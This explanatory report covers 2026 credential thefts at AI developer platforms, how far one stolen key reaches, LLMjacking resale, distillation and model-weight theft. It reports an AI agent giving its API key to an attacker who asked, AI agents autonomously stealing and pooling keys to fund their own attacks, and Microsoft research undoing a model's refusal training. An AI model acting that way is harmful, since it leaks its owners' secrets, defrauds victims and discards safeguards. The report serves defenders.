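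A leak of this sort led to LiteLLM's second compromise. On 27 May 2026 the team put a file containing the master key for an experimental platform into a public code repository. They noticed and flagged the key for revocation, but nobody revoked it. The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026), drawing on the project's own analysis, reports that an attacker used the key on 10 October to obtain a token with control over all of LiteLLM's code. On 21 October the attacker published another malicious version. It was downloaded about 49,000 times, according to Wiz, though one company's build machines may account for many of these downloads.

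LiteLLM had a different explanation on the day of the attack, when it suspected a recently patched flaw and tokens left in log files, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). Two days later, LiteLLM (2026) published its full analysis and said some of its first assumptions had been wrong or incomplete.

### Theft from the platform

Customers who keep their own computers and code clean can still lose credentials that a platform stores for them. Hugging Face's Spaces service hosts users' demonstrations of machine learning applications, many of which need keys for other services. Hugging Face's *Space secrets leak disclosure*, published in 2024, says that the company had detected unauthorised access and suspected that someone had read some of these secrets. SC Media noted that the disclosure did not say how many users this affected or how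 the intruder got in.

Hugging Face revoked some of its own tokens that were among the secrets. A platform can't revoke keys that another company issued, so Hugging Face advised users to replace those themselves. It also removed tokens that belonged to a whole organisation, which had made it hard to trace who did what. It began to move users from tokens with general read or write access to ones with narrower permissions.

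A similar theft occurred in October 2026 at OpenCode, which makes an AI agent for programmers. Its Console service stores a team's keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and other providers, so that team members can use the models without seeing the keys. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* (2026) reports that an intruder got into an old system that OpenCode was shutting down. OpenCode said 1.4% of Console users were affected. Central storage keeps keys off dozens of laptops, but it also lets a thief collect many teams' keys from one place.

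### One stolen key at METR

METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, published an account of how it lost an API key. In March 2026, one of its researchers was running AI agents on a personal rented cloud machine behind a Google login. The researcher had built the application largely with AI, and it contained a flaw that silently disabled the login. METR suspects that the attacker found the machine by searching newly registered websites for AI-related words. The attacker then asked one of the agents for its API key, and the agent provided it.

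Over the next three weeks the attacker used the key to run publicly available models, consuming credits worth about $600,000. METR didn't lose this money, because the model's developer had provided the credits for free. Nobody noticed the attacker's use, partly because the free credits produced no bill. At the time there was also no way to set a spending limit on such a key, and staff were used to heavy traffic and frequent error messages, many of them spurious, from their own large experiments.

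The damage stayed small because METR keeps keys for unreleased models behind separate barriers, and this researcher had no access to them. METR has an interest in saying so, but an outside security firm it hired, Calif, checked its findings. Afterwards METR added spending alerts where it could and shortened the lifetime of its credentials.

### Countermeasures and their limits

A stolen credential is less useful if it expires soon. Suppose a credential lasts L hours, and a thief copies it at a random moment in that time and first uses it d hours later. The chance that it still works is 1 − d/L if d is smaller than L, and zero otherwise. In the October LiteLLM attack, according to The Vanguard USA, the attacker was testing stolen AWS credentials within about four and a half hours. With that delay, a 12-hour credential would still work about 63% of the time, a one-hour credential would always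 have expired, and a key with no expiry date would work until somebody revoked it.

The calculation assumes that the thief copies the credentials once and leaves. Malware that stays on a machine can copy each new credential as it arrives, and a thief can cut the delay to a few seconds by automating the theft. The poisoned Trivy code also collected the temporary credentials that cloud machines receive from their platform. Short lifetimes would have made most of the credentials in an archive like the 153 GB one worthless by August, but would have given much less protection in the first hour.

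Hardware-bound login protects an account only as long as the organisation enforces it. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* describes how, after its March compromise, LiteLLM allowed only one account, bound to a particular office laptop, to publish new versions. In the week of the October attack, the team relaxed this rule so that two engineers could release fixes daily. The attacker held stolen tokens for two engineers and used one to start the release and the other to approve it. LiteLLM's own system then signed the malicious version, so users who checked the signature would have found it valid. The project has since stopped using a stored signing key, so there is one less thing to steal, but an attacker who controls the release system could still use it to sign a malicious version.

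Secret scanning means searching code automatically for strings that look like keys. Standard scanners often miss the places where Wiz found leaks and the key formats of newer AI companies. Wiz lists Fireworks AI's format as one example. A scanner can revoke a key only if someone has connected the scanner to the service that issued it. xAI's key still worked two months after GitGuardian's warning, and LiteLLM's team had spotted the master key more than four months before the attacker used it.

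Rotation, replacing a credential and revoking the old one, is the standard response to a theft, and the order of the steps matters. Trivy's team rotated its credentials on 1 March, more than two weeks before the malicious release. But the process took a few days, and the team did not revoke all the old credentials at once. The attacker could therefore have used a token that still worked to read the new secrets as they were issued, according to the project's security advisory, reproduced in the vulnerability database GCVE (2026).

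The security firm Safeguard recommended that OpenCode's users create new keys before revoking the old ones, which avoids an interruption. That is reasonable if the new keys are stored where the intruder can't read them. If the intruder may still be inside the system that stores them, as at Trivy, the owner has to shut the intruder out first and accept that some services will stop for a while.

Even deletion may not take effect immediately. HackingPassion (2026), a personal blog, reports that deleted Google API keys kept working for 23 minutes. Safeguard advises trying each old key after revoking it to confirm that the service refuses it, a precaution against both this delay and the sort of mistake that Beaumont found.

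## How far one stolen credential reaches

Replacing a stolen credential does little good if the thief has already used it to collect others. The owner also needs to know the credential's reach, meaning everything it opens, either directly or through other credentials it exposes.

Reach is easiest to work out in rounds. Start with the stolen credential and list every place it can read or write. Add every credential that someone could read in those places, list what the larger set opens, and repeat until a round turns up nothing new. Mathematicians call a set built this way a closure. In symbols, let O(C) be the places that a set of credentials C opens, and let K(P) be the credentials readable in a set of places P. C₀ contains only the stolen credential, and each round adds what the thief could now find:

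Cₙ₊₁ = Cₙ ∪ K(O(Cₙ))

The set can only grow, and every organisation has a finite number of credentials, so the process ends with a final set C*, and the reach is O(C*).

### A read-only key that leads to write access

Suppose the support firm from the earlier example gives its AI provider a key, A, which can only read one bucket of past conversations. In one of those conversations, an employee pasted B, the password for the firm's internal ticket system. Months ago, an engineer put another key, C, into a ticket so a colleague could upload a new adapter. C can read and write the firm's model storage. A fourth credential, D, controls the whole cloud account and exists only on a hardware device in a safe.

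| Round | Credentials the thief has | Places newly open | New credentials readable there |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A | Conversation bucket (read) | B |
| 2 | A, B | Ticket system (read) | C |
| 3 | A, B, C | Model storage (read and write) | None |

Someone who steals A can therefore replace the firm's adapter, even though A is a read-only key. Nobody reviewing A's permissions would see the problem, because it is in the bucket's contents. The thief cannot get D, because none of the three places holds a copy. If the firm removed the password from the conversations, A would open only one bucket. If it removed only the key from the ticket, the model would be safe, but the thief could still read every ticket.

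Someone who can change a program can make it give up the credentials it runs with, or use them to create new ones. Techzine's *Attackers exploit LLMs to gain admin rights in AWS* describes an attack of this kind from November 2025, which the security firm Sysdig reconstructed. The attacker found login credentials in public storage buckets that held reference material for AI models. The credentials carried permission to edit a small program in the victim's AWS account, and that program had much broader permissions. The attacker rewrote it to create keys for an administrator and had full control of the account in under ten minutes. In all, the attacker used nineteen identities. K(P) should therefore include credentials that someone could extract or create in a place, as well as those in readable files.

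The calculation can overstate the danger, because a thief has to notice one password among thousands of conversations and the password may no longer work. It can also understate the danger, since the owner can't map links created by undiscovered software flaws.

A tool from Truffle Security identifies the user or role behind a leaked AWS key, lists its permissions and shows which further roles it can take on (Help Net Security, *TruffleHog AWS Analyze reduces remediation time on leaked AWS credentials*, 2026). It also warns when AWS returns incomplete results. A map of roles doesn't cover passwords that people have pasted into chats and tickets, so the owner has to search for those separately.

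A thief often needs no chain. Truffle Security retested 10,616 leaked AWS keys and found that 88% still worked, according to IT Pro's *Researchers warn thousands of active AWS access keys are publicly exposed*. The working keys included 526 root keys, which give access to everything in an account, and the firm also found 242 users with full administrator rights, together about 8% of the working keys. Help Net Security gives a far higher share, 84%, for the keys that Truffle Security "researched closely", but doesn't give the size of that group. Even at the lower figure, the first round of the calculation already covers the whole account for roughly one working key in twelve.

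### Two breaches at Fireworks AI

Fireworks AI discovered its first breach on 6 October 2026. An outsider had used the company's internal credentials to read the environment variables of evaluation jobs, which test how well a model performs, in a limited number of customer accounts. TechRadar's *Uber data breach sees hackers steal license information on thousands of drivers* describes a letter in which Uber told its drivers that the credentials belonged to an employee of its supplier.

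In early coverage, Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026) reported that Fireworks had found no evidence of access to models, training data or queries. TechRadar reported that the company also believed customer datasets and personal information were untouched.

Fireworks later revised its account of the breach. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that the company published an updated bulletin on 9 November, after hiring Unit 42, the investigation arm of security company Palo Alto Networks. In the updated wording that TechRadar quotes, Fireworks said it had originally known only of stolen secrets, such as those used in evaluation jobs, but had since found that the breach affected account and billing information and, for a limited set of accounts, "secrets, datasets,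 and incomplete models".

UNN, citing Bloomberg, describes the "incomplete models" as partially created. If they were checkpoints from late in training, the thief may have models almost as good as the finished ones. But "incomplete" could also mean that some files were missing, in which case the models might be useless.

The first statement was probably accurate about what Fireworks had found by then, but "no evidence of access" is weak reassurance when an intruder has already read environment variables. A cautious customer would have assumed that any keys in those variables, and everything those keys could access, were exposed too. Fireworks has not made clear whether the intruder reached the datasets through keys in the variables or directly with the internal credentials.

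The second breach began on 23 October with a security incident at a sub-provider, a cloud company that hosted Fireworks' research and development machines. The next day, according to the bulletin that Greig quotes, an outsider reached these machines through the cloud company and ran an unauthorised program on them, which led to further losses of customer data. Fireworks says it detected the activity the same day. By then the intruder had gained access to tens of thousands of files, some containing customer data, according to UNN.

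The accounts of what the intruder took differ slightly. Greig lists internal Fireworks data, billing information, datasets and "other AI-related data". Inc. Russia, summarising the same bulletin, explicitly names model weights and says they were taken in the second breach. Cybernews' *Uber confirms data breach exposing thousands of drivers’ personal information* also lists the weights and datasets of certain customers, but does not separate the two breaches. Together, the accounts support the following division.

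| | First breach, found 6 October | Second breach, 24 October |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Way in | Fireworks' internal credentials | Cloud company hosting its development machines |
| Secrets | Yes, for a limited set of accounts | Not listed |
| Billing data | Yes | Yes, without card numbers |
| Datasets | Yes, for a limited set of accounts | Yes, for certain customers |
| Models | "Incomplete models", for a limited set of accounts | Model weights, for certain customers |

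The early claim that nobody had accessed models is therefore out of date for both breaches. Fireworks still says it found no effect on its inference services, the machines that run models for customers and keep no data by default. That does not rule out stolen weights, because an intruder can copy weights from storage without accessing the machines that run them.

A development machine should have been isolated from production and unable to reach customer files. Some accounts could also evidently do more than their work required. Cybernews reports that Fireworks responded by revoking and replacing credentials and service accounts, removing "unnecessary elevated privileges" and tightening controls on the creation of new credentials.

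Fireworks attributes the attacks to a criminal group that wanted to sell access to language models, but UNN reported that nobody had yet identified who was responsible for the second breach. Even if the group was after keys it could resell, it also took customers' data.

### Uber and Notion

Fireworks told Uber about the first breach on 9 October. According to da Costa in *Hackers Stole Uber Drivers' License Data Through an AI Vendor*, Uber cut its data connections with the company and determined four days later that the intruder had accessed personal information. The first notices to state authorities covered 7,870 people in Massachusetts, South Carolina and Rhode Island. The total later rose to almost 150,000 drivers. The intruder had taken their names, addresses, dates of birth and licence numbers. Uber had found no confirmed misuse of the data when it sent its notices.

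Inc. Russia lists Uber among the victims of the breach of 24 October, but Uber had confirmed the loss of data on 13 October, eleven days before the intruder entered the development machines. At least some of Uber's data was therefore stolen in the first breach, in which Fireworks had initially found no evidence of access to personal information.

It is less clear where the driver data was stored. Da Costa describes it as data that Uber had stored with Fireworks, while an Uber spokesperson said only that the vendor "had access to some Uber data". Uber could have protected files in Fireworks' storage by deleting them after use, or files in its own storage by narrowing or withdrawing the permission it had given Fireworks.

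Notion, which makes software for shared notes and documents, learned in stages what attackers had accessed at Fireworks. Infobae's *Notion confirmó que conversaciones con su asistente de IA quedaron expuestas* (2026) gives the timeline from Notion's notice. On 2 November, Fireworks reported that attackers had accessed a small set of data, which at first appeared to be synthetic test data with no customer information. Notion disconnected from Fireworks the next day and deleted everything it had stored there. On 6 November, Fireworks warned that the attackers might have accessed customer data. On 8 November, it confirmed the final list of exposed data, which included transcripts of conversations with Notion's AI assistant.

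The breach affected fewer than 1% of Notion's workspaces. Notion had used Fireworks to classify users' conversations with its assistant for Insights, a feature that shows administrators how their teams use the assistant. UA.News' *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to Fireworks AI Hack* reports that the transcripts contained whatever users had typed, but that most carried no author's name or workspace number and that they left out the results of any tools the assistant had used.

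Some users had typed credentials into Notion's assistant. On 11 November, Notion revoked keys to its own API that it found in the stolen messages. If the intruder took the transcripts on 24 October, which seems likely because Fireworks first contacted Notion after the second breach, those keys had been exposed for 18 days. Notion also advised affected users to change any credential they had entered in the assistant. The breach's full reach therefore includes every service for which a user had pasted a working password.

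Notion says Fireworks agreed by contract not to retain its data, but doesn't explain in its notice why Fireworks was storing the transcripts. The classification may have run through Fireworks' batch service, which needs stored datasets. This is a guess, but it would explain how Fireworks could lose the text of conversations even if its inference service kept nothing.

### Cursor: from old records to a tampered extension

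The Cursor case follows almost the same path as the worked example. Cursor, which makes an AI-assisted programming tool, had issued Fireworks a read-only key to a storage bucket that Cursor used to share data. *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential* (Rojas, 2026) quotes Cursor's finding that an attacker obtained this key from Fireworks. Fireworks named Cursor as one of the companies it was working with after the second breach, so the attacker may have taken the key during that breach.

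The bucket held records of users' sessions with Cursor's coding agent. According to Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension*, most dated from 2025, and all came from users who had not turned on Privacy Mode. Some contained unredacted credentials, affecting fewer than 0.01% of customers.

The attacker used credentials from the records to get into Cursor's internal tools and found archived code, usage figures, some support data, summaries of conversations, and credentials that users had sent to the support team. Since the credentials from the records opened Cursor's internal tools, some of them presumably came from Cursor's staff using their own product. They had probably been valid for a long time. If they came from 2025, they were at least nine months old when the attacker used them.

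On 29 October, the attacker used another stolen internal credential to write to the cache behind Cursor's extension marketplace, where users download add-ons for the editor. The attacker put tampered copies of the extension for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in the cache under the genuine extension's identifier. CNA's *Cursor says up to 5,000 users affected by tampered Claude Code extension* reports that the marketplace served them from about 2:27 a.m. until 1:35 p.m. Pacific time, roughly 11 hours.

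At most 5,000 users received the tampered extension. It tried to collect details such as the computer's name and address and to set up hidden remote access for the attacker. Cursor says the damage was limited because the code contained mistakes and a key step needed administrator rights, which the extension normally lacked. Where it succeeded in setting up remote access, uninstalling the extension doesn't remove that access, so Rojas passes on advice from the security firm Sophos to also remove the attacker's login key and its supporting programs.

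Cursor says the intrusion did not reach its production systems or its customers' code. It bases this on its own investigation, but its general account is credible because it describes an embarrassing chain of events in detail. Cursor first disclosed the tampered extension on 30 October, and its connection to the Fireworks key two weeks later. During those two weeks, a developer who knew of the Fireworks breach had little reason to suspect an extension that carried Anthropic's name.

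Cursor has since deactivated the key, cut Fireworks' access to all shared datasets, replaced the exposed credentials and rebuilt the marketplace.

### Railway: a credential accepted in the wrong place

Railway hosts applications for software developers, who often store keys for AI services in its environment variables. It was one of at least 15 AI developer platforms that disclosed security incidents around this time. Wiz, which compiled the list of incidents, found no flaw common to all of them and too little evidence to attribute them all to one group.

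According to Railway's incident report, the intrusion began on 20 October, when an attacker exploited an unknown flaw in the machines that build customers' applications. Several builds share each machine, and the flaw let the attacker read the machine's own files. One of those files contained a credential for internal tasks such as uploading finished application packages.

The attacker tried this credential on various internal systems and at first failed, according to TechRadar's *Cloud hosting firm Railway says recent breach leads to $740,000*. Then the system that schedules Railway's internal work accepted the build credential as a trusted client. iTnews' *App hoster Railway attackers ran up US$740,000 on stolen AI keys* reports that the attacker could read the stored histories of 353 builds and a copy of Railway's source code.

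The source code mattered because it showed the attacker where to look next. In it, the attacker found a wrongly configured rule in the system that deploys Railway's software, about which identities other systems should accept. Exploiting this mistake yielded temporary cloud credentials, which led to a machine with a credential that could decrypt customers' variables. The full chain was:

build machine → build credential → scheduling system → source code → misconfigured identity rule → temporary credentials → decryption credential → customers' variables

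A search for leaked keys would have missed the misconfigured rule, because the rule was not a stored secret. A map of what a stolen credential can reach has to include the rules by which one system accepts identities from another.

The attacker obtained and decrypted variables from at most 1.85% of workspaces, or about 100,000. Railway stresses that this is an upper limit, not a count of confirmed thefts. The attacker also took 1,852 users' tokens for linked accounts such as GitHub. Database logs show that the attacker searched for variables named like AI providers' keys and favored customers who stored many variables. Fraudulent use of the stolen keys came to an estimated $740,000.

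Railway removed the attacker on 21 October, after fighting the intrusion for about 26 hours. It believes the attacker used AI agents to look for weaknesses, but has not published its evidence. Inc. Russia reports that the company found no evidence that the attacker downloaded customers' code repositories or got into their databases. But some of the stolen variables may hold passwords for databases and services outside Railway. Railway's logs would not record a later login to one of those, so its findings are better evidence of what happened on its own systems than of how far the attacker got in total.

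### Qubole and trust between cloud accounts

Qubole is a platform for processing large amounts of data, including for machine learning. It works inside its customers' AWS accounts, and each customer gives it access by creating a role. The role's trust policy lists the outside accounts that may take on the role, and its permissions determine what the role may do. When Qubole needs access, it proves its identity to AWS and receives temporary credentials for the role.

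This arrangement avoids the common risk of a leaked permanent key, because the customer never hands one over. The temporary credentials expire quickly, which gives some protection if someone copies one. However, anyone who controls an identity named in the trust policy can request new credentials whenever they like.

Between 14 and 26 October, an attacker used two compromised Qubole identities to take on roles that customers no longer used but whose trust policies still named Qubole's account. AndreyEx's *Хакеры используют доверенный доступ к AWS для взлома нескольких облачных сред* describes the investigation by Wiz, which began after another security firm, Sentra, noticed suspicious activity in its customers' accounts. Playtech's *Hackerii au furat date de la zeci de companii* notes that these roles let the attacker into many companies' accounts without breaking into each one separately.

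Once inside, the attacker searched the places where AWS customers keep secrets and tested the credentials found there with TruffleHog, a tool from the firm that sells the reach calculator. The attacker then listed every storage bucket the role could open and downloaded the contents, apparently without choosing particular files. Sentra counted dozens of victims, one of which lost millions of files, and found that the attacker had collected 100 passwords and keys in seven minutes.

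Neither Wiz nor Sentra explains how the attacker compromised the two Qubole identities, and BleepingComputer, which first reported much of this, found no public statement from Qubole. AWS told BleepingComputer that AWS services had worked normally, since the customers had configured the roles for this vendor. That is correct. AWS had no reason to refuse a request that met the customer's own rule, so the customer's other defences matter little here.

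### Cutting the chains

Least privilege is the rule that each credential should have only the permissions its task requires. At Railway, it would have stopped the chain at the scheduling system, which did not need to accept a credential meant for uploading packages. Several other systems had already rejected that credential, but the chain could continue because this one accepted it.

Broad permissions can quickly turn one stolen token into full control of a cloud account. The Hacker News' *UNC6426 Exploits nx npm Supply-Chain Attack to Gain AWS Admin Access* (2026) describes an attacker who stole a developer's GitHub token through a poisoned dependency. The attacker used the token to get the credentials of a service account that could take on a role in the victim's AWS account. The role was meant for deploying software, but it could also create new roles, so the attacker created one with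 full administrator rights. This took less than 72 hours, even though the attacker didn't start exploring until two days after the theft. The Hacker News relays advice to remove standing permission for rare and dangerous actions, such as creating administrators.

A rough calculation suggests why removing permissions can help more than one might expect. Suppose each credential leads, on average, to m more working credentials that the thief doesn't yet have. If m is below 1, the expected total is 1 + m + m² + … = 1/(1 − m). Halving m from 0.8 to 0.4 therefore cuts the expected total by two-thirds, from five credentials to about 1.7. If m is 1 or more, the thief tends to keep finding credentials until the organisation has none left to find. Real credentials vary far more than this assumes, since one administrator's key can give access to hundreds of places while most give access to very few.

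Cursor's key is a difficult case for least privilege because it already seems to have met that standard, with read-only access to one shared bucket. The bucket's contents, which included old records with credentials in them, probably went beyond what the task required. Cursor could have stopped the attack from going further by deleting old records, removing credentials before sharing, or replacing credentials often enough that those from 2025 no longer worked. It could also have kept credentials with write access to the marketplace out of the tools the attacker reached.

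Deleting unused trust relationships would have helped most at Qubole's customers. A company that had deleted its idle role would have lost nothing, because the attacker would have had no role to assume. Companies often leave idle roles in place because they cause no errors and cost no money, so nobody has a reason to check them. Instead of relying on memory, a customer can set a date by which someone must renew or delete the role.

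Network limits make a system accept a credential only from particular internet addresses, so an attacker needs more than a copy of it. The investigators recommend these limits for the roles that Qubole's customers still need, along with narrower permissions and a shorter list of trusted identities. If the attacker used the two identities on a machine outside Qubole's network, the limits would have prevented that.

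Network limits, like bound credentials, do much less against an intruder who is working from an approved machine. If Cursor had accepted its key only from Fireworks' addresses, someone who copied the key to another computer could not have used it there. But the intruder of 24 October was running programs on Fireworks' own machines and might have used the key from those.

The table shows where each measure could have broken the chain. Some entries are inferences, because the companies have not published every step.

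| Chain | Least privilege | Deleting unused access | Network limits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fireworks, first breach (Uber) | Employee's credential could not open accounts outside the employee's work | Driver data or access removed once Fireworks no longer needed it | Credential refused outside the company's network |
| Fireworks, second breach (probably Notion) | Development machines could not open customer files | Transcripts deleted after classification | Little effect, because the intruder used Fireworks' machines |
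| Cursor | Credentials from shared records could not open internal tools | Old records and old credentials removed | Key refused outside Fireworks' network |
| Railway | Scheduling system refused the build credential | No unused link reported | Scheduling system refused connections from build machines, if the attacker used one |
| Qubole | Smaller theft, because each role opened fewer buckets | No role to take on | Role refused outside Qubole's network |

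Customers can apply these measures only where the platform supports them. Scott Piper of Wiz compared storage services modelled on Amazon's S3 at six smaller clouds, according to the security newsletter tl;dr sec. Only Cloudflare, DigitalOcean and Nebius let a customer restrict a key to reading or to a particular bucket. On the other three, Crusoe, Lambda Labs and Vultr, a customer could not have issued a key as narrow as the one Cursor gave to Fireworks. Of the six, only DigitalOcean and Nebius provide logs of who accessed the data.

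## Permission to run a model and permission to copy it

Someone with a key that grants read access to a storage bucket can copy any model in it, while a key to an endpoint normally only lets its holder send queries to the model. News reports call the misuse of either key "model theft". The phrase covers three acts: running a hosted model with stolen access, training another model on its answers to imitate it, and copying its weights. Only copying the weights requires read access to the storage or memory that holds them.

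| | Running | Imitating | Copying |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the outsider needs | A credential the endpoint accepts | The same, plus enough answers to train on | Read access to the weights |
| What the outsider ends up with | The answers | A different model with some of the same abilities | The model itself |
| What revoking the credential does | Ends the use | Ends the collection of answers, but the imitation remains | Nothing to copies already made |
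| Main loss to the owner | The bill | Part of its lead over competitors | Control of the model |

### Running a model on stolen access

The security firm Sysdig coined the term LLMjacking in 2024 for using stolen access to run hosted language models at the victim's expense. The word is based on cryptojacking, in which intruders mine cryptocurrency on other people's machines. Clubic's *Abonnements IA à prix cassés pour les clients* explains how criminals resell the access. A buyer takes out a cheap subscription to an underground service and sends it a question. The service uses a stolen key to forward the question to a commercial model, then passes back the answer. The criminals keep the subscription fee, while the model's provider bills the key's owner for the usage.

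Google Threat Intelligence Group described this trade in *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), published on 2 November with Mandiant, Google's incident response business. According to The Hacker News' *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (2026), fraudulent charges exceeded $100,000 in one day in some incidents, and reached $1 million at some organisations before anyone revoked the access. The victims included financial firms, retailers, and technology and transport companies.

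Some criminal groups now specialise in breaking into companies, while others run what Google calls "LLM Mixers", which pool stolen access from many victims and resell it. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* describes one such service, Jet Night, which offers unlimited use for about $60 a month. A comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250, so Google believes Jet Night can make a profit only with stolen keys. The price gap alone is weak evidence, because AI companies' own subscriptions can also include more use than the same money would buy through an API. But Google also found an attacker supplying Jet Night with stolen keys. That attacker made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours and left one victim with a bill of nearly $1 million.

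Stolen access sells at discounts of up to 97%, according to LB.ua (2026), a Ukrainian news site summarising a Financial Times article. Some sellers promise a free replacement if the AI company blocks the account. Demand seems strong, since ITmedia's *LLM乗っ取りでサイバー攻撃者がコスト節約* reports that the average price of AI accounts more than doubled in 2026 on the criminal forums Google watches. But a low price doesn't always mean theft. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers’ autonomous scans* (2026) mentions a reseller that charged $0.053 per million input tokens (the word fragments a model reads) for GLM, against $1.12 from the official service. GLM is an open model, so the reseller could have been running it on its own machines.

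Some buyers use the access for further crime. The same article describes MONST3R-AI, a hacking tool whose users paste in stolen keys, set a budget and supply a list of targets. The seller claims 1,072 findings on 199 machines, which the security firm Bitsight could not verify. Amazon found a campaign that needed no buyers. Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* reports that AI agents took keys from exposed applications, checked that they worked and pooled them to pay for the agents' own search for more keys.

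A stolen cloud credential can give an intruder access to AI services that the victim has never used. Intruders most often got in with such a credential, and in several of Mandiant's cases the victim's AI services were off until the intruder turned them on. ITmedia describes one case in which an intruder with a developer's leaked GitHub token enabled Google's Gemini service in the victim's account, requested a larger allowance of specialised processors and ran an AI system on the victim's own data.

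### Two keys and a bill

In *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms*, Read and McCarthy (2026), who work at Wiz, followed two companies' keys from theft to heavy use. Both keys gave access to Bedrock, Amazon's service for hosted models, and had leaked through a breach at one of the AI platforms.

Someone tested each of the two keys within 30 minutes of the reported theft, with a single request from a home internet address. The request was for Claude Fable 5.1, which the key could not use, and then for Claude Opus 5.5, which returned a response. For several days afterwards, each key received only 14 to 120 calls a day. The calls on the two keys came about a minute apart, so a single program was probably checking that both still worked.

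Four days after the first test, someone tried one key on a range of models. A few hours later a script checked the account's usage limits, and heavy traffic began 22 seconds later. In 30 hours the attacker made about 800,000 calls. About 90% succeeded, and three quarters of the successful calls went to Opus models. The key's permissions allowed requests to any region, and because the attacker spread the calls across regions, Amazon's rate limits blocked only about 6% of them. The traffic stopped when the company dealt with the key.

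The other key had tighter restrictions and resurfaced after seven days, apparently in a pool for resale. According to Infobae, one internet address used it for about 1.7 million calls in 13 hours, and more than a million succeeded.

Wiz estimates that calls made with the two keys cost over $100,000 in total at list prices, or roughly six cents per successful call. The Jet Night supplier's calls cost the victim almost two dollars each. Price depends on the model and on the length of questions and answers, so an alert based on the number of calls could miss an expensive attack. An alert based on spending would also have missed the test calls. Clubic notes that some attackers request single-token answers to stay below alarm thresholds. The companies' best chance was to notice that a key previously used from a vendor's machines had made a call from someone's home. They had at least four days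 to notice this before the expensive traffic began.

The largest published total for one of the autumn breaches is Railway's estimate of $740,000 for AI keys stolen from its customers' environment variables. Who pays depends on the company that issued the key. iTnews reports that Amazon and Google had begun refunds under their fraud policies, OpenAI was deciding case by case, and OpenRouter, which resells access to many models, was enforcing its no-refund rule. Railway promised to cover whatever the issuers did not. A smaller host's customers might not get such an offer. A breach can also put the host out of business, as is happening to Zeabur, another of the breached platforms.

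### Why revoking the key works

Someone who runs a model with stolen credentials does not have a copy of it. The provider checks a credential with every request, so requests fail once the owner revokes it. Jet Night has announced several outages to its subscribers, and Google thinks the likely cause was victims revoking their keys. A seller that replaces blocked accounts for free can keep its customers, but it has to charge their use to someone else.

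Revocation has to cover everything the intruder created, because revoking only the original key can leave the intruder with working access. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* quotes Google's description of an attacker who continuously created and deleted short-lived service accounts and tracked the cost on the victim's billing page. Another intruder left an account disguised as an internal tool for reducing bills. The owner also has to revoke the key at the company that issued it, not just delete it from the breached platform.

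A fast response matters more here than for most stolen credentials. The Jet Night supplier cost the victim about $120,000 an hour, so waiting until morning could have cost most of a million dollars. But this loss is finite, since the victim pays or disputes the bill and the model remains as secret as it was before.

### Imitating a model from its answers

Distillation means training one model on another model's answers. AI companies use it legitimately to make small models from their own large ones. An outsider can do the same with someone else's model by sending it many questions and using the answers as training examples. The resulting model has its own weights and usually its own architecture. It may match the original on the kinds of questions the outsider asked but be much weaker on others.

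Distilling a model takes a great many of its answers. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The restricted key that Wiz followed allowed over a million successful calls in 13 hours. At that rate, someone could collect 16 million exchanges in about nine days. Questions sent with a stolen key also appear to come from a legitimate customer, whose heavy traffic may look normal.

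OpenCode and another breached platform, CommandCode, blamed their incidents on distillation. Railway suspects that someone sold its customers' keys for distillation, but it has not established whether the attacker ran the resale services involved. Buyers of cheap subscriptions would produce much the same traffic as distillation, so these claims remain unproven without the questions sent to the models.

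A model's answers occasionally reveal some of its weights too. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the final layer of two older OpenAI models for under $20, using only the public interface. They exploited unusually detailed numerical output, which providers have since restricted. One layer is not enough to run a model, so an outsider who wants the full model still needs access to the storage or memory that holds it.

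### What a copy exposes

Nobody can take back a copied model. The file runs without authorization from the owner's systems, and the thief can duplicate it before anyone notices the theft. A court can order an identified thief to delete the file, but the owner can't verify that no other copy exists. Changing the credentials, the encryption key or even the original model has no effect on the copy.

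The most obvious loss is the investment in the model. A competitor with the weights can offer the same model without paying for its data, training runs or failed experiments. This loss shrinks as newer models overtake the old one. The support firm's adapter sits on top of an open model, so its investment is mostly the staff time spent selecting and correcting past conversations.

The owner also loses any safeguard that isn't in the weights, such as a hosted service's separate filters for questions and answers, its logs and its ability to ban accounts. Help Net Security's article on stolen API keys describes criminals moving to open models because they can run them on rented servers where no provider monitors their use. They could run a stolen closed model the same way, and it might be more capable.

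Other safeguards are in the weights, because developers train models to refuse harmful requests. A small amount of further training can undo this. In *GRP-Obliteration*, Russinovich, Cai and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft trained gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on a single request for a fake news article that could cause panic. The model wrote several answers, another model scored them by how fully they complied, and the training reinforced the higher-scoring answers. On a standard test covering 44 categories of harm, gpt-oss-20b's compliance rate rose from 13% to 93%, although the training request belonged to only one category. The test measures compliance more than skill, so a compliant answer might still be useless to a criminal.

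Developers can make safeguards harder to remove by leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on data filtered to remove text about biological threats. The models resisted attempts to restore the knowledge by training on up to 300 million tokens of such text, though they could still use dangerous information in the prompt. This matters little for the support firm, because anyone can already download its base model and remove the refusals. Loss of safeguards is mainly a danger with closed models that are more capable than the open ones.

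A copy can also reveal training data. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) gave models 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that they would continue with exactly the next 50. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had at least an even chance of doing so for about 42% of the passages in the first Harry Potter book. This is a demanding standard, because a model must give the correct token an average probability of about 98.6% to have an even chance of getting 50 right in a row (0.986⁵⁰ ≈ 0.5).

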